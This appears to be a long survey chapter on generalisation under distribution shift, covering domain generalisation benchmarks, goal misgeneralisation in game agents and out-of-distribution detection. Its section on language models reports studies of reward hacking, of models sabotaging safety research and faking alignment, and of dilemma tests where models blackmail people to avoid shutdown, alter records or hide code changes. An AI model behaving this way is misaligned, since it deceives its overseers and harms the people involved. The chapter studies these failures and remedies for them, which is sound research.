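Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, to compare the methods under equal conditions. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the domains are mostly styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera sites. The other two are Coloured MNIST and a set of handwritten digits rotated by different angles.

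The test suite started with nine algorithms: pooling, worst-group training, IRM, four versions of feature matching, a method that trains on blends of examples from different domains, and one that simulates the transfer from some training domains to others. Each test trains a network on all domains but one and measures its accuracy on the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each combination of algorithm and hidden domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

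A developer who trains a model with 20 different settings gets 20 models but can release only one. Developers normally pick the model that scores best on held-back examples, but under distribution shift this can select the wrong one. In Coloured MNIST, predicting from colour works better than predicting from the digit on held-back examples from the two usual training domains, but it fails in the hidden domain. Even if IRM learns to use the digit with one of its 20 settings, the developer will discard that model for one that uses colour.

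DomainBed therefore reports results for three ways of choosing the final model:

- **Training-domain selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from all the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out selection** leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains with them on all the training domains.
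- **Test-domain selection** uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. A real developer has none, so this only indicates what a method could achieve if someone chose its settings well.

These are the average accuracies over the seven datasets:

| Selection | Pooling | Worst-group | IRM | Best of the eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
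| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat pooling by even one point on average, and some scored well below it. On DomainNet, with models selected using data from the training domains, pooling scored 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and worst-group training 33.7%. Carefully tuned pooling also beat the best published results of specialized methods on four datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against their 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger augmentation and better tuning, and they note that the same changes might improve some of the specialized methods.

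The Coloured MNIST results depended heavily on how models were selected. With training-domain selection, all nine algorithms averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% over the three possible hidden domains. With test-domain selection, IRM reached 70.2% and pooling 58.5%. Some IRM settings therefore produced a much better model, but accuracy on the training domains didn't identify them. Leaving out one domain at a time didn't help either, because the dataset has only three domains. After one is hidden for the test and another for selection, only one remains for training, so IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

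### Shifts from real use

Sketches and coloured digits are artificial problems, and a developer who needs a model for sketches can usually collect some. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera sites and new users. The tumour slides described earlier come from WILDS, and ordinary accuracy on them was a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital.

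One WILDS task is to predict how many stars an Amazon customer gave a product from the text of the review. The customers in the test are absent from the training data. Besides average accuracy, the benchmark reports the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, meaning that the model does worse for only a tenth of customers. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, list these scores from the official leaderboard:

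| Method | Average accuracy | Customer at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Worst-group training | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Feature matching (CORAL) | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| LISA, the best listed | 70.7% | 54.7% |

The model is about 18 points less accurate for the customer at the 10th percentile than on average. The best method that uses domain labels recovered only half a point, which is within the margin of error. Worst-group training is meant to help such customers, but it did slightly worse than pooling. It had helped a great deal on Waterbirds, where the test contained the same groups as the training data, whereas every customer in this test is new.

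### Better pooling and better networks

Later work made pooling a stronger baseline. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) still pooled the data but improved the rest of the training procedure. They trained until accuracy on held-back examples stopped rising, then retrained with those examples included. They also started from a better pre-trained network, trained its new final layer alone before adjusting the rest, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. With the ResNet-50 image network, average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method.

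Several of the strongest methods in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison don't compare domains. SWAD, for example, averages weights during training, and raised pooling's score from 64.2% to 66.9%. Adding feature matching raised the score by 0.3 points for plain pooling and 0.4 for pooling with SWAD. Pooling in these experiments does use domain labels slightly, because the researchers drew the same number of examples from each domain, but it doesn't look for differences between domains.

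Part of the gain from better pooling may come from the pre-trained network and not from the training domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* takes a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and compares retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer. On Office-Home, accuracy was 67.9% with only the last layer retrained and 65.5% with the whole network retrained. On the sketches in PACS, which look little like ImageNet's photographs, retraining only the last layer gave 45.9%, while retraining the whole network gave 77.1%. When the hidden domain resembles ImageNet, a method can therefore score well by preserving what the network learned in pre-training.

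Changing the network can matter as much as changing the method. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report these accuracies, with DeiT-S standing for a small transformer network:

| Method | Network | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
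| SAGM, the best listed for ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 69.4% | 48.8% | 43.2% | 61.9% |
| Pooling | DeiT-S | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| MESSI, their own method | DeiT-S | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

Switching to the new network improved pooling as much as the best special method improved ResNet-50, although pooling's score on the wildlife pictures fell by five points.

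MESSI is a more serious challenge to pooling because it leads by 4.3 points on the same network. It has six sub-networks and matches features only between domains that rely on the same sub-network. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues argue that matching features across all domains discards clues that hold in some domains but not others. Their tests on PACS support this. The version with sub-networks but no matching scored 89.1%, matching across all domains lowered this to 87.1%, and the full method reached 90.9%. So 2.9 points of MESSI's 4.7-point lead over pooling on PACS came without comparing domains. The other 1.8 points came from selective matching together with rules that keep the sub-networks specialised and evenly used. Training MESSI took about 12 times as long as pooling with ResNet-50.

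Outside image recognition, Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognize walking, running and other activities from phone motion-sensor readings. They compared pooling with 12 other training objectives on four networks, as part of a study with more than 410,000 runs. When the hidden domain was another dataset, no objective significantly beat pooling, and several were significantly worse. ERM++, itself a form of pooling, came closest to beating it, with a lead of 0.8 points that could be due to chance. When the hidden domain was a different phone position on the body, no objective differed significantly from pooling.

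Combining changes worked better. ERM++ with a network that adapts its filters to each input beat plain pooling by 2.9 points on new datasets, and adding a pre-training step gave a lead of 4.9 points on new body positions. But choosing the final model was still a large part of the problem six years after DomainBed. Napoli and Borin saved each model at many points during training. With all three kinds of change combined, choosing among the saved versions by accuracy on the training domains achieved only 53% of the available gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions.

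### Several kinds of sensor data

Models that combine video, sound and other signals might benefit more from special methods, because a shift can affect one signal without affecting another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MMDG-Bench, training 7,402 networks on six datasets. The benchmark covers pooling and eight special methods, only some of which use domain labels, including JAT, a form of feature matching. The last column below gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain itself.

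| Task | Pooling | JAT | Best special method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions of people, animals and cartoon figures, from video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

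Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but hardly for motor faults, where the best method led by more than eight points. But that method, MOOSA, gets its advantage from side tasks that need no domain labels, such as reassembling scrambled signals. JAT gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points. The best method also changed with the task. MBCD led on kitchen actions with video and sound but came last on motor faults, below pooling. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results overstates what a developer could have gained by choosing one beforehand.

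### Why pooling is hard to beat

Zhu and colleagues explain many of these results by observing that in most image benchmarks, the same rule is best in every domain. The correct label for a dog is "dog" in both a photograph and a painting, so a sufficiently flexible model loses nothing by ignoring the domain. Domain information can lower the best possible error only if the same input has different best answers in different domains, which they call posterior drift.

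Suppose two customers use the phrase "does the job" equally often in their reviews, but one always gives five stars with it and the other always gives three. A model that receives only the text can predict the rating from this phrase correctly at most half the time. Using the customers' identities during training doesn't change that limit, because the model needs information about the customer when it makes the prediction.

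Zhu and colleagues prove a minimum gain from such information. Let $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest possible error rate without a description of the domain, and $R^*_{\text{DI}}$ the lowest with one. Suppose that, given the description, the probability of the best answer always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that two descriptions, drawn independently for the same input, imply different best answers. Then

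$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{DI}} \ge \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

For the phrase "does the job", $\gamma$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, so the guaranteed gain is 25 percentage points, while the actual gain is 50.

In the experiments, the model received a description of the domain during both training and use. On the Amazon reviews, the description was 20 other reviews by the same customer, without the star ratings. Accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. On PACS, where the description named the style, a small CLIP model improved from 95.0% to 95.4%, and a large one stayed at 98.6%.

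The biggest gain was on a set of sentences whose sentiment people had rated differently. Pooling scored 49.1%, and IRM, worst-group training and feature matching scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. A model that also received facts about the rater, such as their age and the region where they grew up, scored 90.5%. That is surprisingly high for a few personal details, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure. The more modest Amazon result also supports the conclusion that domain information can help if the model still has it at deployment.

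The theory covers average error over new domains drawn from the same population as the training domains. Supporters of IRM worry instead about a shortcut that works in every training domain but fails in a new one. A rule that is best on average may do very badly in that new domain.

### Can current benchmarks show the benefit?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the strongest argument against taking DomainBed's results as evidence that domain-aware training fails. A benchmark can show the benefit of avoiding a shortcut only if relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy in the test domain. In Coloured MNIST, the digit rule is right 75% of the time. If colour agreed with the label in 80% of test images, the colour rule would still be more accurate, and a method that ignored colour would look worse than pooling. The digit rule is more accurate only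 when that agreement falls below 75%.

If a shift makes a shortcut harmful enough, models that rely on it more should be more accurate on ordinary data and less accurate on shifted data. The usual positive correlation between the two accuracies, called accuracy on the line, should then disappear. But the paper audited leading datasets and found that most still show this correlation. On this argument, pooling has been beating other methods on benchmarks that don't test whether a model can avoid harmful shortcuts.

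This argument is sound, and it limits what we can conclude from DomainBed's averages. But a benchmark that cannot detect a benefit provides no evidence that the benefit exists. If the line holds for most shifts that researchers have collected from real use, harmful shortcuts may be uncommon, and a developer who expects similar shifts has good reason to pool the data.

Salaudeen and colleagues partly answer this with the subsets they found where the line reverses. According to the MIT EECS article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models in one setting and looked for examples in another that the best models got wrong, separating out those that were merely difficult. The subsets make it harder to dismiss harmful shortcuts as rare. However, searching many examples for ones that good models get wrong will tend to find some,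 so the subsets don't show how often a developer will meet such failures.

If shifted accuracy doesn't rise in line with ordinary accuracy, that also doesn't prove there is a harmful shortcut, so a benchmark designer has to identify the shortcut itself. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to reverse the relationship between the two accuracies.

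The special methods would not necessarily win on a better benchmark either. Coloured MNIST has the kind of shift the argument calls for, a strong shortcut that reverses in one domain, yet no method beat pooling there with training-domain selection. With leave-one-domain-out selection, one feature-matching method scored 42.6% and pooling 34.2%, both well below the 52.0% that pooling reached with training-domain selection. A newer method gives no clearer evidence. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use the training data to choose which kind of invariance to enforce. Their method scored 45.2% in the reversed domain of Coloured MNIST, compared with 27.2% for pooling and 21.3% for IRM, and it led pooling by 2.1 to 4.4 points on three other DomainBed datasets. But they chose the weight of the invariance penalty by accuracy in the test domain, and pooling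 has no such weight to choose. They also kept the image network fixed on those three datasets. In the one test where they retrained it, with PACS photographs as the hidden domain, their method scored 95.0% and pooling 95.1%. They point out that the network already handled photographs well, which left little to gain.

The evidence for using domain labels is therefore still strongest when a developer knows which groups matter and expects to see the same groups again, as with Waterbirds. On a new domain, methods that compare training domains sometimes gain a few points over pooling, but none has done so reliably across tasks when pooling was tuned equally well.

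### What a decisive benchmark would need

A decisive benchmark would need a shortcut that varies in strength between training domains and fails in some of the test domains. Methods can't learn that the shortcut is unreliable if its strength doesn't vary in training, but too much variation makes the task easy for all of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports both problems on Coloured MNIST. After adding a domain in which colour agrees with the label somewhat less often, the methods still did far worse in the domain where colour is reversed than in the others. Adding a domain in which colour is mostly reversed brought accuracies across domains much closer together.

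*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for such shifts in natural interventions like a pandemic. For instance, before a pandemic, the use of a portable X-ray machine might be a good sign that a patient has pneumonia. If hospitals then start using portable machines for everyone, that sign becomes useless.

A benchmark could have 30 training hospitals and ten test hospitals. The link between portable machines and pneumonia would vary across the training hospitals and would have disappeared in half of the test hospitals. Developers could leave out several training hospitals at a time to choose their settings and still have enough left to compare. An independent group would keep the test data secret, and each team would have to say beforehand how it would choose its final model.

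The same model should also have to serve all ten test hospitals. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* found that requiring one model to serve three test domains reduced the advantage of choosing the model with test labels by 35% to 79%. The paper also recommends training from scratch or pre-training without category labels, so that a network doesn't learn label information about the test domain before the evaluation.

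Pooling would need the same network, starting weights and tuning budget as the other methods. Two reference models would help to interpret the scores. One would train on labelled data from the test hospitals, to show how much room for improvement there was. The other would train by pooling images with the signs of a portable machine removed, much as the greyscale images removed colour from Coloured MNIST, to show how much of the drop in performance the shortcut had caused. Another model could receive unlabelled X-rays from each new hospital, to test whether domain information helps more when a model is used than when it is trained.

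If a method that compares hospitals recovered most of the performance lost to the shortcut, without doing worse at the other five hospitals, domain labels would have proved useful. If it did so only when its developers used test labels to choose the settings, researchers should work on how to choose models before inventing more training methods. If well-tuned pooling still matched it, developers would do better to collect data from hospitals where the shortcut fails.

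## Does varied training teach the intended goal?

Under distribution shift, an agent can lose its skill, or it can keep the skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in that order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept its view normal but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner competently past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, earning less than if it had stood still.

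Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent represents a goal internally. An average success rate doesn't distinguish this failure from a loss of skill, but pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. Varied training that improved only the agent's skill could therefore lead to worse outcomes.

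### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced to test agents on new levels. A character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with many different layouts but with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to run right.

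Scores alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That looks like partial success only without a baseline for comparison. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often the coin is collected in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

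The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to run right, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

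### How much variety is enough

Most Procgen agents needed far fewer than a hundred thousand levels to play new levels well, but training on that many didn't help here because the coin's position never varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun.

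Why can so little be enough? In the photo studio example, the pictures from Studio B had to outweigh the advantage that the colour shortcut had in Studio A. In CoinRun, running right has no such advantage. Suppose an agent that runs right gets a moved coin 59% of the time and an agent that seeks the coin always gets it. With 2% of the coins moved, running right lowers the success rate by

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.59) \approx 0.8 \text{ percentage points.}$$

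That is a small loss, but it is the only difference between the two aims, and training favours whichever earns more.

Training rarely finds the best policy, though, and it may stop before such a small loss matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far training may fall short of the best possible average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still count as a successful result of training. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

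In their experiments, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary domain randomisation, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. The share of varied levels needed was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in one where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

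The kind of variation matters as well as its frequency. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position in every level, but only within a region near one corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to make rare levels count for more. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the reward it misses there:

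$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. An adversary, which is a second program, looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary serves up more such levels without anyone having to tell it what the wrong goal is. This resembles worst-group training and gives a similar guarantee for any mixture of levels, but nobody has to define the groups.

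With this method, 1% of levels was enough in the corner maze. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best achievable reward, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But when it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary randomisation in the game with keys and chests.

### Features that nobody varied

Both remedies need levels in which the two goals require different behavior, and the reward in those levels must be correct. A designer who suspects that the agent is heading for the coin's usual position can move the coin. An adversary can find the problem even if the designer doesn't suspect it, but only among the levels that the game can generate. If the game always puts the coin at the right-hand end, running right has zero regret in every level.

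Some of these features are easy to overlook. In one of the games Shah and colleagues used, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes of the otherwise unchanged game, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training with 100-step episodes solved the problem, but a designer would first have to suspect that episode length mattered.

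Outside games, there is no obvious limit to the number of features that stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" gave the same results until the pandemic began. No developer would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, or a shortage of clean water, or changes in many other conditions that had stayed the same.

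As in the vase example, the training data sometimes doesn't determine which aim is right. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer meant the colour or the shape, and the agent could not have learned which from seeing the line in different parts of the maze.

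*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses learning theory to study how many stand-ins for the intended objective a learner must see in training to do well on the whole family of stand-ins. Each stand-in is a set of training tasks. As with guarantees for new domains, any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the stand-ins used in training relate to those left out.

### Reward hacking in language models

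Language models can learn the wrong goal from uniform examples too. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. Given "6 + 2", the model responded "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples contained questions, so they were as consistent with always asking first as with asking only when a value was unknown.

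A more serious case begins with reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a loophole. A model meant to write a working program might make the program exit before the tests run. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is faulty, but the question about variety is similar: if a model has learned bad behaviour in one setting, does later training on good behaviour remove it everywhere?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes. The setting was close to Anthropic's real training, and the researchers gave the models hints about the loopholes. Once the models learned to cheat, they also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

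The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards the model for good answers to chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists more varied safety training as one of three remedies that worked. The other two were preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The latter, known as inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

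Other teams have partly confirmed that learning to cheat can lead a model to misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an open model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misbehaviour elsewhere rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned. A reproduction at the UK AI Security Institute, which the forum post also describes, found consistent cheating but inconsistent misbehaviour elsewhere. The effect therefore seems real but dependent on the model and the training.

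Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure program code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. But when told to format its answers like code, a model trained on just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The chat data had taught the model to behave well in chat, but some misalignment remained for prompts that looked like code.

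The order of training made a difference. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless chats, the code-like instruction brought out misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases. That was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but the chat training had evidently removed most of the problem. The rate is also much lower than the 70% in Anthropic's agent tests, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

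### Which safety data carries over

Anthropic's later work looks more closely at the training data. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, where it could reach its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the failures of Claude 4 on such tests mainly to gaps in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without any use of software tools. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, with these average results over the three tests:

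| Extra training data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

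The small effect of the first dataset is surprising, since its dilemmas closely resembled the tests and every answer was right. The advice data resembled the tests much less, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. The advice data also produced the best overall score in a broader automated check of the model's behaviour.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of situations. The advice dataset's answers had been rewritten to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. So a dataset can differ from the test in the right way and still achieve little if its answers don't explain why one action is better than another.

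Variety also helped, though the effect was smaller. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat tasks with harmful requests and added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemma tests still improved somewhat faster than with the plain chat tasks.

Narrow training can improve a model's behavior in familiar situations without making it behave well in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and rarely blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

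These are a company's results about its own models, and the researchers tried many datasets before settling on the best. Choosing a dataset by its score on the dilemma tests is a milder form of test-domain selection in DomainBed, and the broader check only partly addresses this problem. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would prevent reward hacking, and they say they can't rule out dangerous situations outside their tests.

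### Independent tests in 2026

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Independent researchers have mostly studied this kind of document training, and their results are less encouraging.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models that resembles CoinRun. A model assigns crews to trading ships in an invented world, and can either follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of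 the time.

Then they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the right answer was the cheapest crew instead of the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

This is the reverse of the CoinRun result. A few examples in which the goals conflict can determine which one an agent learns, whether or not a designer included them deliberately. A developer can correct the agent's goal by adding a small number of good examples, but a few faulty tasks in a large training set can teach it the wrong one. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) finds that rule-breaking can become frequent even when only a minority of training tasks reward it.

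Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the worked examples but still covered them in the documents. The documents raised the share of correct choices under those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Both models fully learned the five clauses that the worked examples demonstrated. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of them. These experiments used an artificial task and mostly a single training run per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

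Jose and Stastny tried to keep a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving in other ways. They first trained it on some 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores elsewhere were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests.

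Other results favour broad training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* reports that safe behaviour and rule-breaking learned in some tasks both carried over to new tasks and scenarios, and that the safe behaviour adapted when the model received wider permissions. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a model that wrote and graded its own training tasks from a written set of principles and a list of domains, and reports broad improvements outside the training distribution. Since the model also judged its own answers during training, any blind spot in its judgement could have ended up in the result.

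### Does variety remove the wrong aim?

On an optimistic reading, varied training leaves the intended goal as the only one that fits all the data, so the wrong goal disappears. The CoinRun results support this for a single known feature, because agents that saw a few moved coins in training also went for coins in new levels. The advice dataset is the best evidence for language models, since training a model to discuss other people's dilemmas changed what it did when it faced dilemmas itself.

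The pessimistic reading is that training removes the bad behaviour only in the kinds of situation it covers. The results from the agent tests after chat training, the code-like instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all fit this reading better. So does a later study on Anthropic's research blog, which tested agents in new simulated workplaces after the progress on blackmail and found cases of agents altering records and hiding a code change.

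The pessimistic reading currently has more support for language models, at least where the training data only shows correct behaviour. Data that explains the reasons for that behaviour seems to help models generalise further, but nobody knows how far. Good scores on known tests can't show which reading is right, because both readings predict the same behaviour in situations covered by both the training and the tests.

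### Telling the two readings apart

In a useful experiment, one group would give several copies of a model a wrong aim, for instance by rewarding them for cheating on some tasks or for preferring low prices to fair rules. A second group, which doesn't know the aim, would design the safety training and produce narrow, broad and full versions, as in the experiment proposed for conditions absent from training. Here the narrow version would get safety training only in chat, and the broad version's varied training would leave out one kind of setting, such as work that involves money.

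All three would need equally well-reasoned answers, because otherwise differences in answer quality could explain the result. The first group would test the models in the setting left out of the broad version. The tests would include prompts that resemble the original faulty tasks, where Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misbehaviour, and cases where the wrong aim earns an especially high reward.

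The tests would also have to look like ordinary work. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, any training method would look successful.

If the broad version behaved almost as well as the full one in the missing setting, even with those prompts, the benefit of varied training would extend beyond the situations it covered. To check whether the wrong aim was gone, the first group could then retrain both the broad version and a model that never had the aim on a few examples that reward it. If the broad version needed far fewer examples to regain the aim than the other model needed to learn it, the safety training had only suppressed it.

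## Can a system tell when an input is unfamiliar?

A system must detect that conditions are unfamiliar before it can respond by abstaining, asking for help or switching to a fallback policy. Most research on this problem uses image classifiers. A detector scores how strange each input seems and flags the input if the score passes a cut-off chosen by the developer. For example, if a network has learned to sort photographs into cats, trucks and aeroplanes, the detector should flag a photograph of a dog.

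### How detectors score an input

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that the classifier already produces. If $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to class $k$ for input $x$, the detector takes the highest one,

$$\max_k\, p(k\mid x),$$

and raises an alarm when it is low. A picture with 40% for cat, 35% for truck and 25% for aeroplane would set off the alarm, but one with 97% for cat would not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace this method to a paper from 2016 and note that newer methods often fail to beat it.

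Other detectors measure the distance to the training examples. The network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$. The developer calculates the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary within classes. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$\min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

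The matrix gives less weight to deviations in features that vary a lot among familiar images. If one feature has a typical spread of 10 and an unrelated one has a spread of 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first and 25 in the second.

An ensemble is a group of networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. Their disagreement can serve as the score. Let $H$ be the entropy of a prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $M$ networks' predictions $p_i$, then

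$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i) + \text{disagreement}.$$

If every network gives 50% to cat and 50% to truck, the average is uncertain but the networks don't disagree, and the picture may show both. If half the networks give 100% to cat and the other half give 100% to truck, the average is the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

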